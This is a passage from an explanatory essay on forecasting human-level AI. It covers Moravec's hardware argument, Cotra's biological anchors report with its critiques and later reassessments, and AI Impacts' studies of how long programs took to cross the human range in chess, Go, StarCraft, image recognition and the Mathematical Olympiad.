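Moravec answered that AI had advanced whenever researchers got faster machines. From 1960 to 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near one million instructions per second, because researchers had moved from shared mainframes costing millions to cheap workstations of about the same speed. After 1990, the power available to AI programs doubled yearly. Robots that could once only track a white line began to follow roads, and programs began to recognize speech. If he is right, the three decades before 1990 are poor evidence that human-level AI is hard, and Davidson's method of counting calendar years gives them too much weight.

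Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, later followed a similar course. Dettmers notes that good ideas from the 1990s were impractical until researchers could run them on graphics chips.

Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's choice of chess, vision and speech as examples. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought slow computers were holding the fields back. Those researchers had instead chosen areas where they believed programs lacked knowledge, and where faster computers might not help much. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious, and that reproducing it requires both fast computers and a great deal of accumulated knowledge.

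Hanson also asked whether funders should fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers, whose computers double in power each year, reach human-level AI in year 20. If funders keep only ten researchers and spend the savings on hardware, those ten have enough computing power by year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in time. By his answer, the date therefore depends on how many experiments researchers must run, which can't be calculated from the retina or the price of computers.

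Carl Shulman defends the emphasis on hardware in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He attributes more of AI's progress to hardware because computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of AI researchers has grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy asks in reply whether a chatbot built like ELIZA, a 1960s program that followed simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 however large a computer it ran on.

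Christiano's chess comparison helps explain why they disagree. He estimated that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of over 1,000, so by that measure hardware contributed more than software. But the returns from running a 1995 program on faster computers diminish too quickly for it to reach the standard of 2015, so faster hardware helps most when there is an algorithm that can use it.

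Human-level AI may also need less computing power than the brain. John McCarthy, who led the AI laboratory at Stanford where Moravec was a student, thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. The history since then is evidence against his view, but an algorithm better than the brain's could still run on a slower machine. Human-level AI therefore doesn't strictly require hardware as fast as the brain, and such hardware isn't enough to produce it.

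Moravec did not foresee which software would work. According to 虎嗅网's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026), he said in his 2026 interview that he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people programmed for particular functions. He was surprised that neural networks, which learn their abilities from data, had so quickly become good enough to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. His forecast could still be right despite that mistake because it assumed that people would find some way to use the hardware, without specifying which.

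The change in software affects what a forecaster should measure. Moravec estimated the speed of a computer that could run a humanlike mind. But developers must also train such a system, and they cannot work out from an adult brain's speed how much training it will need. One of Gwern's questions for Moravec is whether he would now replace the retina calculation with an estimate based on training computation, data or the efficiency of algorithms.

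## Can the computation needed to train a human-level system be estimated from biology?

Moravec asked how fast a computer must run to match a brain. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked how much computation developers would need to train a humanlike mind. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used biology to estimate the total FLOP of the training run, then estimated when someone could afford it.

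A biological anchor is a quantity taken from biology, such as the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, used to estimate a quantity nobody has measured. Cotra wanted to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), in the form of a single model whose copies would speed up economic growth tenfold. She thought such a model would have to learn new jobs about as efficiently as people do, or do the hardest parts of scientific research, so her target is close to human-level AI, though not identical.

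### One childhood or all of evolution

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A person takes about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or 32 years, to go from birth to peak productivity. If the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, as Carlsmith's work suggested, the total is

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,

only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

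Cotra doubted that a run of this size would be enough, because machines learn from experience much less efficiently than children do. GPT-3 processed as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while human professionals need only a few years. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects. She therefore set the anchor's median a thousand times higher, at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

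Cotra then ruled out values below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and reduced the probability of values up to 10<sup>27</sup>. She reasoned that some AI companies could already have afforded runs well above AlphaStar's, and would have paid for them if the result were a transformative model. The correction removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10<sup>28</sup>.

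The evolution anchor counts the computation of every animal brain since the first neurons, over roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. For most of that time, animals with large brains were rare or absent, so Cotra took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor. She assumed that 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at any moment and that each performed 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second. The total is

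10<sup>16</sup> seconds × 10<sup>21</sup> animals × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

Engineers could probably train a human-level system with less computation than evolution used, because evolution did not keep populations small to save computation, and an animal's survival is a noisy test of its intelligence. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than evolution did in one second, yet the program was far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. Cotra still did not lower her estimate, partly because it might have missed other computation, such as that done inside cells before neurons existed.

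### Training a network the size of a brain

The remaining four anchors start with the size of a model and then work out how much training it needs. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP for each second's worth of experience, ten times her figure for the brain. Judging by the neural networks of 2020, it would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That is slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. The calculation is

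training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points.

The number of data points grows with the number of parameters *P*, roughly as *P*<sup>0.8</sup>.

The length of a data point is harder to estimate. Cotra called it the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI describes as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. One word may be enough when a model is learning to predict the next word, but it might take years to tell when a model is learning to run a company. Many tasks fall in between. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to beat people with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

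As an example, Cotra estimated the cost of a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> parameters and 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per second of experience:

10<sup>11</sup> × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

At 2020 prices, this would have cost about $200 million, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

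Cotra considered short, medium and long ranges of horizon for a transformative model, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year. She took the long range seriously because people learn new skills quickly, and natural selection probably refined that ability over hundreds of millions of generations. If developers had to select for it the same way, each test could last as long as an animal's generation.

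Researchers might also find shortcuts. Human teachers can reward a model immediately for steps that will help later, much as parents reward children for doing homework. A model may learn short pieces of reasoning and combine them into long ones, or apply skills learned on short tasks to longer ones. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

The genome anchor uses a long horizon but far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so evolution searched over compact instructions for building brains, without specifying every synapse. If engineers could do the same, a model might need only 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> parameters. Cotra doubted that they could design such a model within a few years. The anchor's reasoning also implied that training a model to learn video games should have cost less than $3 million in 2020, but nobody had managed it despite various attempts.

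| Anchor | Median training computation with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| More than any anchor | none given | 10% |

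These are the figures in Cotra's report. Summaries differ, and Epoch AI's gives the short horizon 15 percent and the long one 20.

Cotra set the weights by judgment, first estimating how likely it was that each computation-heavy method, or something needing less computation, would work. She put this at 90 percent for evolution and 80 percent for the long-horizon network, then divided the 80 percent among that network and the anchors needing less computation according to how plausible each seemed. She acknowledged that other people's intuitions could reasonably differ.

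### When could someone afford it?

The cost of a training run depends on the price of computation and on how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra forecast both, along with the amount that developers would be willing to spend:

- **Algorithms.** The computation needed for the same result would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. OpenAI's measurements on image recognition showed a halving every 16 months, but Cotra expected slower progress on a broad goal that researchers couldn't optimize for directly.
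- **Prices.** The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling about a millionfold.
- **Spending.** The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040. Spending could eventually reach 1 percent of the output of the world's largest economy.

Together these gave an 8 percent chance that someone could afford to train a transformative model by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The probability crossed 50 percent in 2052, and Cotra gave her median as 2050. Cotra recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the model also gave about 15 percent by 2036, and that these figures were close to her overall view at the time. Davidson's method of counting past failures gave 8 percent by 2036.

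When Cotra released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its numbers were "very much in flux". She had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, which later turned out to matter most.

### Does biology limit what a machine needs?

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* rejects the whole approach. It argues that a brain and a neural network work differently, so the computation that produced one doesn't determine the computation needed for the other. The essay parodies the approach with the argument that, because the brain runs on about 20 watts, AI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

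Yudkowsky also expected people to discover better methods than those of 2020. He thought that if the existing methods needed another thirty years, someone would probably find a new one first, just as nobody could build an airplane in 1900 but people could in 1920. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, first summarized the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022). By Alexander's account, Yudkowsky thought the computation needed was somewhere between that of a childhood and that of the whole of evolution, and that new methods would bring it closer to that of a childhood. Yudkowsky gave few dates, though he had made a not entirely serious bet on 2030 at even odds.

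Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, answered that the anchors still set useful limits. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics point out. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he adds that most of Yudkowsky's critique targets assumptions Cotra did not make, for example about how closely her estimates of computation determine the date.

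The evolution anchor shows how such a limit could work. Developers with as much computation as evolution used could search by brute force for a system as capable as a human. They might find a method that uses less computation, but they probably wouldn't need more. Epoch AI similarly calls Cotra's question a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of transformative AI, because training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build it.

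Treating the biological estimates as upper limits answers the objection that a machine need not copy the brain, because a better design would only bring the date forward. But it doesn't justify a median of 2050, because Cotra's weights concern the minimum computation that would be enough, and an upper limit doesn't show how far below it that minimum lies. The evolution anchor is an upper limit only if developers could create environments that favor intelligence and their search wouldn't stall before reaching it.

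Another response is to leave biology out. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses neural scaling laws, which describe how a network's errors fall as developers add computation. It extrapolates these laws to estimate an upper limit on the computation needed for a transformative model, then adds forecasts, like Cotra's, of spending, prices and algorithms. The forecaster still has to judge how well a transformative model would have to predict.

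### A few inputs decide the date

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually be able to afford the computation for almost any anchor. At the 2020 price of about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar, the cost of the evolution anchor works out to 10<sup>24</sup> dollars, roughly ten billion times the annual output of the world economy. That anchor can set a latest date for human-level AI only if prices fall enormously or algorithms become far more efficient.

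A forecasting tournament in 2022 showed how much Cotra's forecast depends on these trends. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, kept Cotra's estimates of the computation needed but replaced some of her other forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
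| Spending doubles every | about 2 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Computation needed halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Using the superforecasters' median forecasts moved the date from 2050 to about 2090, even though they expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. The largest cause was their forecast of slower growth in spending. The tournament's questions did not exactly match Cotra's inputs, because they asked about retail chip prices and covered only image-recognition algorithms. By mid-2023, the most expensive training run had cost more than the superforecasters forecast for 2024.

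The superforecasters also didn't accept the rest of Cotra's model. With their inputs, the model gave a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave less than 4 percent. They used a somewhat different definition of transformative AI, which required world output to grow by more than 15 percent in a single year.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) questions whether the exercise should narrow anyone's uncertainty. The estimates of the computation needed span more than twenty orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra used ranges for the computation needed but single values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved, which made her final probabilities too confident. He also suspected, correctly, that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed.

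### What did Cotra get wrong?

In 2023 Davidson extended Cotra's model to let AI systems speed up AI research. For example, if algorithms normally improve threefold a year and AI doubles the pace of research, they will improve ninefold in a year (3 × 3). According to Alexander's 2026 reassessment, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this change moved the median arrival date for artificial general intelligence from 2053 to 2043.

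In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with measurements and projections from Epoch AI. Alexander applies most of the results to Cotra as well. He says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas the rate based on Epoch AI's figures is 10.7-fold.

In Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which includes better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure is also 3.6, but for physical computation alone. Multiplying that by a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms gives about 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute, allowing for rounding.

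A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose a transformative model needs a trillion times the effective compute of the largest training run in 2020, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. This is roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor. The years needed to close the gap are (arithmetic):

- at 3.6-fold a year: 12 ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or 2042
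- at 10.7-fold a year: 12 ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(10.7) ≈ 12 years, or 2032

Cotra's date was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow. She expected spending to double about every six months until 2025 and about every two years after that. Multiplied together, her inputs for the later period give growth of between 2.3-fold and 2.6-fold a year. At 2.5-fold a year, the gap would take 30 years to close.

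Alexander mainly blames the forecast of algorithmic progress. He says Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the falling price of computation, though they ignored the growing length of training runs. But they expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200 percent. If the expected total was 3.6-fold, the algorithmic forecast accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale (arithmetic).

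| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Computation needed halves every | Gain per year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2–3.5 years | 1.2–1.4 times |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1.6 years | 1.5 times |
| OpenAI, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI, December 2022 | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Epoch AI, as used by Crox | 7.6 months | 3 times |

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mostly on OpenAI's results from a single image-recognition test. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can vary by a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy ways to reduce computation on that test, but many remained at the frontier of AI. Cotra had instead expected slower progress on the broader goal, and so lowered an already low estimate.

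She also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought. According to Hadshar, Cotra said in 2022 that a newer chip offered two to three times as much computation for the money, and that large companies paid a half to a third of the price she had assumed and used their chips more fully. Multiplied together, these corrections give a factor of between 6 and 14. At 10.7-fold annual growth, a factor of ten equals only about a year of growth, so the growth rate still matters much more.

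Newer estimates of growth don't change the simplified calculation much. With Epoch AI's slower 2022 estimate of algorithmic progress, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in about 2033. With Sarma and colleagues' fourfold to sixfold growth in physical computation and a threefold improvement in algorithms, it closes in 2030 or 2031.

Cotra moved her own median forward to 2040 in August 2022. Alexander thinks it has probably come forward again since.

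### Were the critics right?

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late but not, so far, about why. Yudkowsky expected a new method to overtake the existing one. Instead, developers kept scaling up neural networks, which improved faster than Cotra expected. The main change since 2020 is that models now use more computation to reason before they answer, and Alexander doesn't think this is different enough to count as a new method.

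Nostalgebraist was right that a few inputs controlled the result, but the important one was algorithmic progress, not Moore's law. He had mentioned it almost as an aside, noting that Cotra based her forecast of it on one paper about image recognition. Cotra provided a spreadsheet in which readers could change her assumptions, but her published forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

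Alexander finds that the strange high and low anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the medium-horizon network hardly changes the forecast date. He can't tell whether the method worked as intended or Cotra was lucky. Faster growth in training compute also makes the choice of anchor less important. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, developers would reach the lifetime anchor's median 8 years after GPT-3 and the evolution anchor's median after 31 years. At 10.7-fold a year, they would need 4 and 17 years (arithmetic).

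### Have machines passed the lifetime anchor?

Developers have already used more computation in training than a brain performs while growing up. Epoch AI estimates that training PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or two and a half times the brain's total. If the largest training run has grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, it reached about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2026, or about 600 times the brain's total. If algorithms have also improved threefold a year, that run is equivalent to about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is fifty times Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor (arithmetic).

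No model has yet accelerated economic growth tenfold, so the literal version of the anchor, in which a machine learns as efficiently as a child, is wrong for the methods developers have used so far. Cotra's adjusted version is harder to rule out because she gave it a long tail of values above the median. In 2020, she counted the lack of valuable AI products as strong evidence against it. That evidence is weaker now that companies have built the enormous data centers she forecast, although they may be spending in anticipation of profits.

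Alexander argues that recent abilities rule out the short-horizon anchor too, because METR's measurements show that AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet the world hasn't been transformed. But METR's time horizon measures how long a task a system can complete, while Cotra's effective horizon measures how long each round of feedback takes in training. Cotra explicitly allowed for skills learned over seconds to carry over to longer tasks. Systems that learned mainly by predicting the next word can now do hours of work, which is, if anything, evidence for the short horizon.

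Training compute is a better test. At 10.7-fold growth, developers would reach the short-horizon median of 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP in late 2027 and the medium-horizon median in about 2031 (own calculation). If growth continues at this rate and no transformative model appears in the early 2030s, the anchors that require less compute will look much less plausible.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations, but agreement with other forecasts doesn't test whether the date is right. Crox corrected the growth rates using data that Cotra didn't have. He had no comparable data for the computation that a human-level system needs, so the new date still depends on guesses drawn from biology.

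The date also assumes that computation keeps growing rapidly. If the physical computation used in the largest training run grows 3.6-fold a year and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, the cost of the largest run rises from GPT-3's $4.6 million to about $100 billion in 2030 (own calculation). Cotra didn't expect developers to spend that much on a single run until 2040.

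## How long does AI take to go from human level to superhuman?

Moravec and Cotra forecast when AI will match people. AI might then take days or decades to surpass the best people. Programs are already superhuman at some individual tasks, so a forecaster can use those tasks as a reference class and look at how long programs took to go from human level to superhuman at each one.

Yudkowsky expects general AI to cross the human range quickly because human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals. On a scale that includes mice, he places a dull person and Albert Einstein close together. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that similar brains can perform very differently. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Harmful mutations also appear in every generation, so people would vary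 in intelligence even if the best human brain were extremely hard to improve, just as breaking a random part can make a machine worse even if it is hard to make better. Neither the similarity of brains nor the variation in ability shows how hard it is for engineers to get AI across the human range, so the remaining evidence is the record of what programs have done.

### Seven crossings

AI Impacts has published a series of short studies, most of them in 2020, on when programs reached the bottom and the top of the human range at various tasks. The researchers had to define these levels separately for each task. They used player ratings for chess and Go, and matches against people for draughts and the strategy video game StarCraft. For classifying photographs, they and a few friends took the test. The poker dates come from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that follows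 the same template.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | higher rating than any human, 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | beginner, about 1956 | six draws with the world champion, 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | probably better than the top-ranked player, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | recent learner, 1998 | win over a strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
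| Limit hold 'em poker | above average, 1997 | unbeatable play, 2015 | 18 |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | just below expert, 1996 | level with eight specialists, 2016 | 20 by these dates, "around ten" in the study |
| Classifying photographs | untrained person, 2012 | one trained person, 2015 | 3 |

### Chess, rating by rating

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how a game will go:

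expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(opponent's rating − own rating)/400</sup>)

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500 and a professional at 2200. Magnus Carlsen set the highest human rating, 2882, in 2014. The figure for 1984 below comes from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a post that follows the yearly lists of the Swedish Chess Computer Association.

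| Year | Program | Rating | Points gained per year since the row above (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | – |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 31 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 58 |
| 2020 | the association's top program | 3558 | 47 |

The highest rating a human had reached by 2006 was Garry Kasparov's 2851. The chess program Rybka was rated 51 points higher, which implies an expected score of 57 percent against him. The best program of 2020 would be expected to score 98 percent against Carlsen at his peak. Programs improved at a similar pace before and after they passed the champion, so reaching the top of the human range does not seem to have affected their progress.

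The starting date is uncertain because it relies on an unsourced graph by Moravec, and another unsourced graph shows a program rated above 1000 by around 1950. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 could be an earlier end date, which would cut the interval to 40 years, but AI Impacts notes that winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. The association's ratings come mainly from games between programs, so they are only roughly comparable with human ones.

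Programs spent most of the 49 years below professional level. If ratings rose in a straight line between 1984 and 2006, a program on the Swedish list reached professional level (2200) in about 1994, 12 years before programs became superhuman. Human-level AI has to match competent workers, not just beginners, so the time from professional to champion is a better guide to what happens after human-level AI than the time from beginner to champion.

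### Different finishing lines

We have to infer when AI surpassed the best human Go players. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017. Grace (2020) points out in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that this alone doesn't show AlphaGo was the better player. But a new version that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version would have beaten Ke Jie in more than 11 percent of games, the October version would have beaten him in more than half. It is less certain when programs reached beginner level. The first Go program dates from 1968, and programs had passed beginners by 1987, so AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman, though we don't know how much more.

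The draughts program Chinook drew six games and won none in its 1994 match against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew with cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers that programs reached beginner level, the start of the interval, in 1956, partly from reports that IBM's share price rose fifteen points when the company showed its draughts program to shareholders. The endpoint for poker is unusually strict, because researchers had to compute a strategy that no opponent could beat. Another program had beaten a team of professionals several years earlier.

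*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends the interval in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa 5–0, a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. The study's table labels this "superhuman", but its text describes only a high professional level. The date when programs reached beginner level comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and it is for the original game, whereas AlphaStar played the sequel. Critics also complained that AlphaStar could control the game faster and more accurately than any person, which *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) considers mostly correct. In summer 2019, AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15 percent of 90,000 European players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft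 II*, so up to roughly 135 people could still have been at its level or above.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye, which specialists diagnose from photographs. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says that programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to expert level. That doesn't fit the dates, because the first program is from 1996 and the one that matched experts is from late 2016, about twenty years later. The specialists caught 82 percent of cases and correctly cleared 95 percent of healthy patients. On the same two measures, the 1996 program scored 88 and 84 percent, and Google's 2016 program scored 97.5 and 93. Programs from 2007 and 2013 did worse than the 1996 program if the two percentages are added together. The research groups used different sets of images, so the comparison is imperfect, but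 it looks as though there was little progress for two decades and then a sudden improvement.

Image recognition went from human level to superhuman in the shortest time, but it also has the least human data. In the ImageNet test, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five untrained people scored between 74 and 89 percent, with a median of 81. The neural network AlexNet scored 84.7 percent in 2012. The best human result came from an annotator who studied the categories and then got 5.1 percent of 1,500 images wrong. A program achieved a lower error rate in 2015.

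*AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same annotator as an average human and requires half that error rate for superhuman performance, which moves the date to 2017. Nobody competes seriously at ImageNet, so nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after years of practice. The human range in chess and Go is wide partly because some people devote their lives to the games. A program may cross the human range faster on tasks where few people have trained hard enough to widen it.

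### The Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

A newer case is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which students under 20 try to solve six hard proof problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. A problem is worth up to seven points. The problems are new every year, and the conditions for AI systems have also changed.

| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Conditions | Graders |
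|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | people translated the problems into formal language; up to three days per problem | two prominent mathematicians |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | original wording, students' time limit | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | students' rules, by OpenAI's account | three former medalists for each proof |
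| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 each | problems supplied after the students' exam, with a deadline | IMO organizers, by the companies' account |
| 2026 | a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models | 30 | official entry | official IMO graders |

Measured against the students, AI systems hardly improved at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2024 and 2025. They were near the top tenth in both years, although their scores rose from silver to gold level. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that 58 of 609 contestants reached the gold threshold of 29, one point above the AI's score. In 2025 the AI systems scored 35, exactly the gold threshold, and The Express Tribune reports 67 gold medalists among 630 contestants.

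The main advance from 2024 to 2025 was in the test conditions. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the 2024 graders, as writing that students allowed as much time as the AI "would undoubtedly have scored higher". A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported a result achieved within the students' time limit and without translating the problems. They add that the IMO checked the answers, but not the system or how the company ran it.

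The 2026 results moved AI to the top of the student ranking. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that seven of 666 contestants had perfect scores. It also reports four more perfect scores, by leading models that an investor tested on the problems himself. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), agents based on Anthropic's Claude models graded those answers, and one of the four models was also from Anthropic.

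AI graders can be too generous. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the Nemotron team's AI graders gave about two points more than the official graders. They had accepted proofs of the two hardest problems that the official graders gave one point each. Two points can decide a medal, since the system's official score of 30 was one point above the gold threshold.

A perfect score also doesn't show that an AI system is superhuman at mathematics. Seven teenagers got the same score, the test allows no higher one, and adult mathematicians can't take it.

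### Are the crossings getting shorter?

The intervals in the first table shrink from 49 years for chess to 3 for photographs, and AI went from silver to a perfect score at the IMO in only two years. This trend is partly a selection effect, because the studies include only finished crossings and most date from 2020. A crossing that began in 1998 could appear in a 2020 study only if it took 22 years or less. One that began that year and took as long as chess did would end in 2047, so it would be missing from the table. Bergal's half-life for conjectures avoids this problem because it accounts for those that are still open.

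Summarizing text is one task on which AI progressed slowly. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates the first attempt to 1958, beginner level to 2005 and average human level to 2019. The last date is generous, because a study that year found factual errors in 8 to 30 percent of computer-generated summaries that paraphrased the source.

The selection of tasks can also make the intervals too long. AI Impacts mostly studied board games, where people had kept records of programs struggling for decades. It did not study arithmetic, at which computers surpassed people almost as soon as engineers built them.

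The IMO's two years also cover much less ground than the 49 years of chess. The students are among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so AI entered near the top of the range. A fairer comparison is with the last stretch of older crossings:

- **Chess:** about 12 years from professional level to superhuman, by the estimate above.
- **Eye disease:** 20 years from just below expert level to expert level.
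- **Go:** less than two years. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and by 2017 AlphaGo had beaten the top-ranked player.
- ***Jeopardy!*:** two or three years from the level of a weaker champion to a win over the best, which IBM's Watson achieved in 2011.

The IMO result falls within this group's range, at the fast end. For the quiz show, AI Impacts guesses that the full crossing from beginner level would have taken at least a decade. A comparable figure for contest mathematics would count from when a program first matched an ordinary adult.

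For the same reason, the time AI systems take to saturate a benchmark, or get nearly every question right, doesn't measure how long they take to cross the human range. A benchmark's designer chooses where it starts, usually with questions too hard for current systems, and sets the highest possible score. Suppose a chess benchmark had launched in 1994 with a professional as its easiest opponent and Kasparov as its hardest. Programs would have saturated it in about 12 years, a quarter of the time they took to cross the human range. The highest score a system can earn by answering correctly may also be below the maximum. Researchers have found that about 6 percent of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so the last few points partly measure agreement with the labelers' mistakes.

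AI systems are becoming more general, which is one good reason to expect them to go from human level to superhuman faster. The systems that mastered chess and Go could do little else, and the same was true of Google's 2024 entry at the IMO. Its 2025 entry was a version of a general-purpose model. When one model does thousands of tasks, a single improvement can move it up the human range on many of them at once. But Google also gave the 2025 version extra training on proofs and provided it with a collection of good solutions and hints for IMO problems, so the result doesn't show how far general improvement alone would have taken it.

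The software used to run a model also affects its score. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes running five models on the 2026 problems with different programs to manage their work. GLM 5.2's score rose from 20.7 points to 32.0 without any change to the model itself. Better software for existing models can therefore produce what looks like a year's progress. However, models below the frontier failed to solve the third problem in all 18 of their runs with the two agent programs. AI models judged these proofs too, though three former medalists reviewed their verdicts.

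### From one task to all of them

AI becomes superhuman across cognitive tasks only when its slowest skill gets there. The average crossing time can be a poor guide to that date. Imagine that AI needs just three skills:

| Skill | Reaches human level | Crossing time | Becomes superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2010 | 30 years | 2040 |
| B | 2020 | 10 years | 2030 |
| C | 2035 | 3 years | 2038 |

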